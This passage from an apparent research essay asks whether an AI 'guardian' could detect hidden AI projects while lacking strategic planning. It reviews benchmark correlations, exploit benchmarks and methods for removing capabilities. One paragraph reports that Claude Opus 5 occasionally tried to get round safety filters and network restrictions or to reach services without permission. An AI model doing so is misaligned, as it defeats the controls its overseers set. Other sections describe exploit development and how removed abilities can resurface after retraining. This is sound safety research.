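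Language models show the same pattern more strongly. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) took 3,862 models listed on Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They compared these on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one, but the statistical model that fit the data had only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading.

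More recent analyses have also found one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used a much smaller sample. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of tests than any of the others.

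| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation explained by one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks created since 2023 | about half |

The last two rows come from principal component analysis, which is similar to factor analysis but not identical, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable with the others. The percentages also depend on which tests and models the researchers chose. Krakauer's five benchmarks are a narrow set of academic tests covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, so it isn't surprising that they give the highest figure. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that an earlier study found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) where Ilić and Gignac found one. It treats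 this conflict as a sign that researchers haven't yet sampled a wide enough range of abilities.

The bigger gap for a guardian is that these tests barely measure detection or strategic planning. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests measures strategic planning or the kind of detection a guardian would do. Epoch AI's set comes closer because it includes Balrog, a benchmark in which models play games that require planning. Balrog has a weight of 0.27 in the main component, almost as high as the 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions. So skill at planning in games seems to rise with the other skills tested, though playing these games is very different from outwitting a government.

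### A worked example

A one-factor model shows what such correlations would imply for a guardian. Suppose researchers score many models on detection and planning, and express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average model. Call the scores D and S. The one-factor model assumes that both depend on a single general ability, g:

D = λ_D g + e_D

S = λ_S g + e_S

The loadings λ_D and λ_S measure how closely each skill follows general ability. The e terms cover what is specific to each skill and are assumed to be independent of g and of each other. The correlation between the two skills is then the product of their loadings.

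Take loadings of 0.90 for detection and 0.85 for planning. These are illustrative, but they fall within the range of 0.64 to 0.96 that Ilić and Gignac found for their tests. The correlation is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. If a model scores 3 standard deviations above average on detection, its expected planning score is 0.765 × 3, or about 2.3 standard deviations above average. The actual score would vary around this figure with a standard deviation of

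√(1 − 0.765²) ≈ 0.64

If the scores follow a normal distribution, only about one model in 740 would be this good at detection, and the chance that such a model plans no better than the average model is about 0.02%, or one in 5,500. A guardian with strong detection and limited agency is therefore unlikely to arise by accident.

However, "average" here means average for an AI model, whereas the design requires planning at or below the human level. The correlation doesn't say where people stand on the models' scale, and the answer makes an enormous difference:

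| Human-level planning, relative to the average model | Chance that the strong detector plans at or below human level |
|---|---|
| Equal to the average model | 0.02% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 2% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 32% |
| 3 standard deviations above | 86% |

If human strategists are still well ahead of nearly all models, a model that is excellent at detection could easily be a worse strategist than humans, even though the two skills correlate strongly. But this gap would probably be temporary, because as developers release better models, the average model's strategic ability moves closer to the human level, and the guardian's would rise too. A developer who relied on the gap would have to stop upgrading the guardian before its strategic ability caught up.

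### Why the correlations are not a law

Part of the correlation comes from the passage of time. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warns that the range of release dates inflates these figures. A model from 2019 will score lower than a model from 2025 on almost any test, so two benchmarks that include both will rank them in the same order even if the skills they measure are otherwise unrelated.

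Suppose that detection and planning each have a correlation of 0.8 with release date. Among models released at the same time, the correlation of 0.765 from the worked example would shrink to

(0.765 − 0.8²) / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.35

A model 3 standard deviations ahead of its contemporaries on detection would then be only about 1 standard deviation ahead on planning, with a 13% chance of being average or worse at planning.

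Krakauer split the models into periods to see whether the correlations changed. On a set of four benchmarks, the main component's share was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when developers improved models mostly by making them larger. It fell to 80% for the next seven models, then to 64% for four models released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The average correlation fell from 0.90 in the first period to 0.43 in the last. This would be expected if specialised training were improving some skills without improving others, but four models are far too few to show it, as Krakauer acknowledges.

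The example is quite sensitive to which correlation is right:

| Correlation | Where the figure comes from | Expected planning score | Chance of average planning or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.765 | The worked example | 2.3 | 0.02% |
| 0.68 | Epoch AI, benchmarks in different categories | 2.0 | 0.3% |
| 0.50 | Top of the usual range for human tests | 1.5 | 4% |
| 0.43 | Krakauer, the last four models | 1.3 | 8% |
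| 0.35 | The worked example, with release date held fixed | 1.0 | 13% |

Even in the bottom row, a randomly chosen model is fairly unlikely to have an uneven profile. But a developer who wants a guardian doesn't choose a model at random, and the correlations come from models whose developers were trying to improve almost everything at once.

Epoch AI's analysis of the general dimension describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each skill requires separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but useless for anything else, whereas early language models trained only to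 predict web text beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

If the link between detection and planning is contingent, a developer can keep a guardian's planning weak by leaving out the training that would improve it. But if the link is deep, better detection brings better planning whether the developer wants it or not.

Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world, partly because developers spend heavily on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if every skill came from a single underlying ability. It also found a second, much smaller component in the scores. Models that rank high on it do well at tasks such as operating a computer, and relatively badly at understanding video and at advanced mathematics. The five highest-ranking models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". It suspects that the component reflects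 Anthropic's focus on coding agents, models that write software with little supervision.

An uneven guardian would need roughly the opposite profile, with excellent vision and poor performance as an agent. It is encouraging that models differ in this way at all. But the component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores to calculate it. A low rank is also relative to a model's other skills, so a low-ranked model isn't necessarily a poor agent. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, is one of the five least Claude-like models, but it was among the most capable models of 2025.

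### Weaknesses that every model shares

Correlations only show differences between models, so they miss any weakness that all models share. If every model scored zero on a test, that test would have no correlation with anything. Comparing a single model's skills with a person's is a better way to see its relative strengths and weaknesses.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored two of OpenAI's models on ten domains of human cognition, based on a well-established theory in psychology. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean that a model matches a well-educated adult.

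| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's abilities were very uneven in 2025, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, but they didn't match what a guardian needs. It got full marks for planning but only 4 out of 10 for vision, which a guardian needs for satellite images. It also scored nothing on the part of memory retrieval that measures whether a model avoids making things up, which would produce false alarms in a guardian.

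That result is weak evidence of strategic ability, because planning is worth only one point out of 100 and the sample question has no opponent. It asks for a travel itinerary that fits some dates and flight connections. The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult, so it can't show whether a model is superhuman at anything. Both models are at least a year old, so any weakness in vision or memory may be smaller now.

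A long campaign requires the planner to remember what it has learned. A harness can store notes and show them to the model later, so a lack of long-term memory limits strategic planning only when the model runs without such a harness. A guardian would need the same memory to follow a suspicious site from month to month, and a developer could hardly remove it for strategic planning while keeping it for detection.

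Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar weakness when they adapted three psychological tests for ten models. In one, the model opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to reopen boxes it has already searched. The model was given its full history of moves, so it didn't have to remember anything. People with the same history scored about 0.98 out of 1. On the hardest version, with the boxes shown only as pictures, several models scored close to zero and GPT-5 scored 0.63. Adding a text description with no new information raised GPT-5's score to 0.99.

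The first of those scores turned out to reflect GPT-5's difficulty with pictures, though an engineer could mistake it for evidence that the model can't keep track of a search, which would be a serious handicap for a planner. Many apparent limits on planning could also come from how the facts are presented, and an operator would remove those limits without further training by putting the same facts into text.

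### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Computer security offers the closest real test of whether a model can have strong detection without strong agency, because researchers can measure how well it finds flaws and how well it exploits them in the same software.

Exploiting software takes persistence and a long chain of steps, so it is a much better test of agency than a multiple-choice exam. But it happens in one technical field, and the software under attack usually stays the same while the attacker works, so a model could be excellent at exploitation and still be poor at strategic planning.

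Anthropic drew attention to both skills in April 2026, when it gave a limited group of organisations access to a model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could secure important software. It considered the model too dangerous for general release. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports the model's results on three benchmarks.

ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Each model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has 300 turns to build an exploit. The benchmark automatically checks for 16 capabilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes, known as arbitrary code execution. Every model could trigger the flaws,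 but only recent ones got further. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so with the standard harness. One other model did so twice with a proprietary harness, so a test of the model alone can underestimate what it can do.

ExploitGym tests each model on 898 flaws in widely used software, allowing two hours per flaw with the usual security defences switched off. Mythos Preview broke in through the intended flaw 157 times, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Mythos Preview also broke in another 69 times through a flaw the testers hadn't chosen. Those break-ins don't count towards the main score, but they are perhaps the clearest sign of agency in the results, since the model reached its goal by a route nobody had pointed out.

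The third benchmark, SCONE-bench, tests both skills. The model must find a flaw in a smart contract, a program that holds and moves digital money, and then steal the money in a simulation. Mythos Preview was the only model that succeeded on all 12 contracts in the updated version. It stole about $35 million in simulation, roughly $15 million more than the next best model.

Anthropic's staff ran the Claude models in these tests, which is a reason for some caution, although the creators of ExploitBench verified the results on their benchmark. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside analysis, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about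 3 months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models were about equal, partly because they relied on tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI found the evidence on discovery much harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws reported across 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so many more people were looking for flaws. Earlier models might have found the same flaws if somebody had paid for an equally large search. The security startup AISLE claims that even small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview.

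Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its code is among the most heavily audited in the world and other AI tools had reportedly already examined it. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but four were false alarms and the other was real but minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

In this case, exploit development jumped, while discovery, which was already good, may have improved only modestly for a given budget. The uneven guardian would need the opposite, with detection improving faster than agency. The contrast still suggests that the two skills don't always improve at the same rate, although part of it could arise because discovery lacks a good benchmark that still leaves the best models much room to improve.

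The design requires superhuman detection, and the evidence suggests that the models' clearest advantage over people is speed, as it was with satellite images. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the latest models did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. The software company Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, but said that the model hadn't found any entirely new classes of flaw.

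### Why a better attacker raises fewer false alarms

Mythos Preview's main advantage in discovery may be that it raises fewer false alarms. According to Epoch AI, this is partly because it is so good at building exploits. A suspicious line of code may be harmless because another part of the program blocks the attack, but a working exploit shows that the flaw is real.

A guardian needs this kind of two-stage check when real cases are rare. Suppose a model reports 100 possible flaws and 20 are real, the same proportion as in the curl test. If it can build exploits for 12 of the real flaws and none of the false ones, engineers can start repairing those 12 at once. The other 88 reports still include 8 real flaws, so a team that ignored them would miss 40% of the real ones. Failure to build an exploit is only weak evidence that a flaw is harmless, and even weaker if the model is bad at building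 exploits.

This creates a problem for the uneven guardian, because its designers want to limit the same skill that makes its alarms trustworthy. The security company MindFort says that a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, can't confirm that an attacker could exploit what it has found, because its safeguards prevent it from attacking a live application.

The conflict is less severe than it first appears, because a guardian with limited exploit skills could still confirm many flaws, though it would be worse at ranking them. Confirming that a flaw exists often requires only triggering it, for instance by crashing the program, and Cheng and colleagues found that even models that couldn't build a full exploit could do this. Those models had the patch to show them where to look, so the same check would be harder for a flaw that nobody has confirmed. Full exploits are mostly useful for judging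 how serious a flaw is. Some flaws look minor but become dangerous in combination, and two companies that used Mythos Preview said that its ability to chain such flaws helped them decide what to fix first.

Outside computer security, people usually have to confirm what the model detects. This makes it easier to keep the model's agency limited while its detection is strong, but each check takes much longer.

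### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes the model as close to the more expensive Claude Fable 5 in intelligence, but behind Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview and is modestly better than it at cyber tasks.

The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic's report on its safety tests, describes abilities that partly resemble an uneven guardian's. Opus 5 is better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, at identifying flaws, but "substantially behind Mythos 5" at exploiting them. Anthropic didn't specifically train Opus 5 for cyber tasks, and thinks any skill it has at them probably comes from general improvements.

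Quartz (2026) reported figures from OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, and MindFort published figures for two other tests:

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 as a share of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, flaws found | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, working exploits | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 52.4% of trials | 88.4% of trials | 59% |
| ExploitBench, average capabilities out of 16 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 94% |

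The first two rows are the most relevant because they show almost no gap in finding flaws and a large one in exploiting them. The last row makes this contrast less clear. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so Opus 5 may complete most of the steps about as often as Mythos 5 but fail more often at the end. If so, a fairly small improvement could close much of the gap in full exploits. MindFort sells security services and isn't an independent tester, so its figures deserve less weight than the system card's general conclusion.

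SecurityWeek, a trade publication, says Anthropic presents the gap as the deliberate result of not training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. Quartz adds that Anthropic took the same approach with Opus 4.8, and that Opus 5's cyber performance still rose as a by-product of broader improvements.

Anthropic also restricts what Opus 5 may do. Its safeguards let users search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs, which attackers search more often because they rarely have the source code. According to MindFort, the safeguards also block requests to build exploits, though companies can apply to have such restrictions lifted. These safeguards limit what the model is allowed to do, and a change of settings can remove them, while only the missing training limits what it is able to do.

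### What the gap means for a guardian

The Opus 5 results support the contingent view that developers can shape a model's profile, but they may also have a simpler explanation, which is that exploitation is harder than detection. If a single ability lay behind both skills, a slightly weaker model could match a stronger one at detection and still fall behind at exploitation.

The size of the gap makes this explanation less convincing. A common way to compare scores on tests of different difficulty is by the odds of success, the number of successes per failure. In the simplest statistical model with a single ability, the ratio between two AI models' odds is the same on every test. For finding flaws, the odds are 4.0 for Mythos 5 and 3.9 for Opus 5, a ratio of about 1.04. For the Firefox exploits, they are 7.6 and 1.1, a ratio of about 7. A single ability could still explain both results if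 nearly all the flaws Opus 5 missed were practically impossible to find, so that no model could score much above 80%. Otherwise, the two models differ in how their ability to find flaws compares with their ability to exploit them.

The two models also differ in price and overall capability, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from Anthropic's decision to leave out exploitation training. A controlled experiment would train two copies of one model, identical except that only one received that training, and compare them at both tasks.

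The results also support part of the deep view. Opus 5 became better than its predecessor at cyber tasks without specific training for them. Leaving out that training seems to have slowed the growth of its exploit skills, but general improvements in coding and reasoning still raised them. A developer who kept improving the detector in this way would have to keep checking whether its exploit skills had caught up.

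A model that is bad at developing exploits can still be good at planning. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in agentic coding, computer use and long knowledge-work projects. It was comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research. These skills are much closer to general agency than exploit development is, and Anthropic was trying to improve them. If Opus 5 needed an exploit to reach a goal, it might find another tool that could build one, or look for a route that didn't require one.

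Anthropic saw a small example of this resourcefulness when its staff used Opus 5. The model occasionally tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to gain access to a service without permission. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the aim was always to finish the user's task. The rate was about the same as for Mythos 5, so Opus 5's weaker exploit skills didn't noticeably reduce it. A guardian would do far more work than a single user's assistant, and the evidence it needed would often be behind a barrier.

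Current models still fall short of expert human attackers, at least in long operations. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to carry out an attack from beginning to end, Epoch AI lists success rates of 17% for Opus 4.8, 29% for Mythos Preview and 37% for Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs simulated networks that an agent must take over by itself. Mythos Preview completed one of these, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. Models that fail most of the time are arguably still weak planners in this field, but success rates are rising quickly.

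Any such measurement also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic has already replaced Opus 5 with a newer model, which Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* describes as equal to Claude Fable 5.1 on most work and 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5. That description doesn't show whether the gap between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them remains. Anyone who used a commercial model as a guardian would need to test both skills again with every release. They would also need to test planning outside computer security, where Anthropic had no reason to limit Opus 5's abilities.

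## Training methods that could produce a strong detector with weak planning

A developer who wants a guardian that is strong at detection but weak at planning could train a detector that never learns to plan, or take a general-purpose model and remove its ability to plan. Researchers can now remove knowledge of a subject from small language models fairly reliably. Planning is harder to remove because it is a general skill, and researchers haven't tried to remove it in the main experiments.

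### Training a specialist from scratch

The simplest way to get a narrow system is to train it on only one task. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi, started with the rules and a neural network with random settings. It played against itself, searching ahead to find better moves than the network would pick alone. The network then learned to imitate those moves and to predict the winner, and the cycle repeated over millions of games. AlphaZero beat a leading program in each game. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned instead from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out and published over several decades.

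AlphaZero plans very well, but only in board games, and AlphaFold doesn't plan at all. It would be ideal to train a detector of hidden AI projects the way either system was trained, but neither method fits the problem well.

AlphaZero's method needs a simulator, and the rules of Go make one possible because they determine exactly what each move does and who has won. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) note in *MONA* that this let people trust a strategy they didn't understand. When AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, top players thought it was a blunder, but the reward in Go is perfectly specified, so a move that leads to a win is good.

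A simulator of hidden AI projects would have to model how a builder buys chips through intermediaries, chooses a building and hires staff, and what traces each choice leaves in images, meter readings and documents. Its programmers would include the methods of concealment they knew about, and the detector would become excellent at finding those. Self-play would also need a simulated builder that got better at hiding as the detector improved, so the developer would train an expert in concealment as a by-product.

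AlphaFold's method needs many labelled examples, and there is no comparable collection of confirmed covert AI projects. Even the sample of ordinary data centres for Clymer's satellite classifier contained only four below 10 MW.

This shortage makes testing difficult too. If a detector finds all n real cases in a test, the lowest sensitivity that fits the result at 95% confidence is

0.05^(1/n)

For four cases this is 47%, so a detector that catches all four might still miss half of all projects. Showing a sensitivity of 99% would take about 300 real cases without a miss. Showing a false-alarm rate of 0.002%, the rate required in the earlier example, would take about 150,000 innocent cases without a false alarm. Checking 10,000 sites a month would produce that much data in 15 months, if repeated checks of a site are independent and somebody can confirm that the sites are innocent.

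A government could reduce the shortage of training examples by building and hiding decoy clusters, though each would be expensive. Developers could also use the many declared data centres to train specialist models for parts of the job, such as recognising chillers in satellite images or unusual loads in power records. These models would pose almost no risk of strategic planning, but they couldn't read a planning permit or trace a chain of shell companies. They would work well as sensors for a guardian, which would still need a more general system to interpret what they found.

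### Drexler's plan to distil, specialise and combine

Eric Drexler, who later helped to develop the night-watchman idea, suggested a way of getting narrow systems out of a very general one. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, assumes a difficult situation. AI systems can already build better AI systems, nobody understands how they work inside, and nobody knows how to make a superintelligent agent safe. He proposes the following steps:

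1. **Distil.** An AI rewrites a general system to be as small as possible while still passing tests of its ability to learn. MDL stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest adequate specification.
2. **Specialise.** Copies of this nearly empty learner each study a different, audited curriculum. A second round of distillation can then remove whatever a specialist doesn't need, including its ability to go on learning.
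3. **Restart.** Each specialist begins every task from the same saved state, so it can't build up information about the world from the tasks it receives.
4. **Combine.** Fixed interfaces connect the specialists into a larger system.

Distillation removes knowledge because knowledge takes up space. A learner can't work out Chinese or English vocabulary from general principles, but it doesn't need to store any because it can acquire it later. Drexler argues that the smallest possible learner likewise won't include a specific plan for acting in the outside world, because such a plan has to contain many facts about that world.

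His main example of a combined system is a team of AI modules that does engineering. One module discusses requirements with the user, another turns them into a formal specification, and others generate designs and test them in simulation. A curator stores good designs in a catalogue, so the system can build on earlier work even though the individual modules retain no memory of it. A guardian could keep its case files the same way.

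Drexler's paper proposes a method but reports no experiments. The method would also suit a guardian less well than an engineer. A specialist in hypersonic aircraft doesn't need language, politics or geophysics, but a specialist in hidden AI projects would need language, business, law, geography and a fair amount of politics, which are close to the subjects one would teach a strategist.

A more basic difficulty is that distillation would remove particular plans but keep the ability to make new ones. Drexler expects his learner to retain something like the formal sciences, including logic, statistics and systems science. It would presumably also retain general methods for searching through sequences of actions. He concedes that reasoning from ends to means is a continuum that includes both circuit design and strategic planning. He also warns that safe specialists could be dangerous when combined.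 An image reader, a document reader and a module that chooses what to investigate next would each be narrow, but together they would form an investigator.

### Distilling a model after unlearning

Distillation now usually means training a "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". It is useful for removing abilities because it fixes a weakness in unlearning, which is further training that suppresses something a model already knows but that a few steps of retraining can generally undo.

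*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that this weakness can persist even in a model that behaves almost exactly as if it had never seen the unwanted material. The researchers trained an "oracle" model without that material, then trained an ordinary model, which had seen it, until its outputs matched the oracle's almost exactly. When they retrained both on the unwanted material, the ordinary model learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, which started with random weights and was trained to copy the same oracle, learned it about as slowly as the oracle did.

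So two models can behave identically even though one still has a hidden ability. This matters for the ceiling on S because a guardian could fail every planning test, then pass them after a few steps of retraining.

Lee and colleagues turned the finding into a procedure called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. They begin by suppressing the ability with an ordinary unlearning method. They then damage a copy of the suppressed model by shrinking its weights and adding random noise:

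θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

Here θ is the model's weights, N is the noise and β sets the noise's scale. The setting α runs from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which replaces its weights with noise. Finally, the damaged copy learns from the suppressed model until it recovers nearly all the wanted skills. A higher α makes the removal more durable but takes more compute. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

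Those results come from small models with artificial tasks. In one test, a model with 100 million parameters (adjustable weights) lost its Korean but kept its English. In another, it lost multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. UNDO worked less well when Lee and colleagues used it to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It made relearning harder but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled for too short a time, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

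The arithmetic test is the most relevant one for a guardian because it shows that a skill, not just a collection of facts, can be removed while a closely related skill survives. But multiplication problems are easy to recognise, and addition doesn't depend on multiplication. To apply UNDO to strategy, a developer would need a set of planning examples to suppress and a set of detection examples to keep. Many examples would belong in both sets, such as working out how a smuggler would route chips past customs.

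The student also inherits the teacher's flaws. On arithmetic, the best unlearning method left the model with 80% accuracy on the wanted problems and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which scrambles a model's internal processing of the unwanted material, did worse on both, with 62% and 6.8%, and distillation after RMU gave weaker protection. If a teacher had lost half its detection skill along with its planning, its student would lack both too.

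### Filtering what the model reads

A developer can try to prevent a model from acquiring an ability, rather than remove it later, by filtering the pretraining data, the text a language model learns from first. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*, filtering out biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments.

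The filter works in two stages. A keyword search first passes the roughly 92% of documents that contain few or no blocklisted terms. A small classifier then checks the rest and discards those it labels dangerous. The classifier uses less than 1% of the compute used for training. A stricter version omits the classifier and discards everything the keyword search catches, about 8% of pretraining documents.

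The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer about dangerous biology without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues measured no loss on other subjects. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. Adding documents full of false biology, which was meant to strengthen the effect, gave no clear benefit over filtering alone.

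The filter's main weakness is that it doesn't stop the model from using information it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of a topic, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked against both retraining and such a passage.

Testing for ignorance is also hard, because a model can answer some questions correctly without knowing the subject. On the standard set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues had to drop the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A written test of strategy could easily have similar shortcuts, which would make it overstate the guardian's ability.

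Discarding whole documents wastes useful text, because a page about growing vegetables may contain only one sentence about food poisoning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as a neighbouring subject worth keeping. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. During training, the model either received those tokens without learning to predict them or received a blank symbol in their place.

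Using blanks worked better. Rathi and Radford measured the effect by calculating how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about 1/7,000 of the computing they had used, compared with about 1/30 when they filtered whole documents. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from medical exams in India and the US. They were slightly worse at biology but no worse at other subjects. Retraining the largest model to the unfiltered level took 13 times as many tokens as retraining after RMU.

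Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but the largest was still tiny by commercial standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a forbidden ability from the few examples that slip through, or from material it finds with a search tool.

### Confining an ability to removable weights

Filtering fails if the labels are poor, and labels for planning would probably be poor. Gradient routing tolerates bad labels better. It lets the model learn the unwanted material but steers that learning into a reserved set of weights, which the developer then deletes.

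During training, each weight in a model has a gradient, which shows how changing that weight would reduce the model's errors. Gradient routing controls which weights each piece of text may change. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a test on a 0.7-billion-parameter model in which 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", could change only a small block of units in the first eight layers. The researchers deleted the block and then retrained the model on virology. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still 0.182 higher on hazardous biology, but only 0.032 higher on general educational text.

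Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. It divides the training text into three groups:

| Text | What happens during training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | The gradients of all the other weights become zero, so only the reserved weights change | Keeps the unwanted knowledge in one place |
| Labelled as wanted | The reserved weights are zero while the model reads the text | Teaches the model to manage without them |
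| Unlabelled | Normal training | Lets the developer leave uncertain cases alone |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

This works even with incomplete labels because unlabelled text on the unwanted subject tends to change the reserved weights anyway. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted material, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the model retained about as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many. This leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest in that comparison had only 64 million parameters.

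In a more realistic test, the researchers removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters that had trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring the biology took 350 steps of retraining, compared with 50 after RMU. It also took 350 steps after strict filtering, but that filtering had removed chemistry, medicine and earth science as well. Masking slowed the learning of general knowledge as much as a 5% to 6% cut in computing would have. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not what the models could do.

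Other results are less favourable. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports using similar masking to isolate passages that a model had memorised. The model was worse than a standard one even before the reserved units were deleted, and deleting them did more damage the longer the model had trained. Shilov and colleagues argue that their way of masking gradients is less disruptive, and the small penalty they measured supports this. Still, the two results together suggest that confinement works only when the rest of the model can do without the confined part.

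### Removing a subject or removing a skill

Most of these experiments removed knowledge of a subject or a language, and the exception removed a narrow arithmetical skill:

| Work | Removed | Kept | Kind of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Korean | English | A language |
| Lee and colleagues | Multiplication and division | Addition and subtraction | A narrow skill |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Weapons-related biology | Other subjects | A subject |
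| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Biology and other subjects | A subject |
| *Gradient Routing* | Virology | General text | A subject |
| Shilov and colleagues | Spanish | English | A language |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Other subjects | A subject |

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, such as facts about dangerous biology, because a filter can find nearly all of it. Filtering has been much less successful against tendencies such as toxic language, which don't depend on precise knowledge. Planning is an ability rather than a tendency, but like toxicity, it doesn't depend on any particular set of facts.

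Planning is also far more widespread in text than biology, which makes up 3.7% of the tokens in the Wikipedia experiment. Planning appears in military history, business news, novels, legal disputes and software projects, and a guardian needs to read most of these to understand its evidence. Rathi and Radford tried filters that removed up to half of all tokens, and the more aggressive ones made the models generally worse. They acknowledge that their classifier identifies text related to a subject, when ideally it would identify the text that produces the ability. These are mostly the same text for medicine, but nobody knows which text produces planning ability, so a classifier would have little basis for choosing what to remove.

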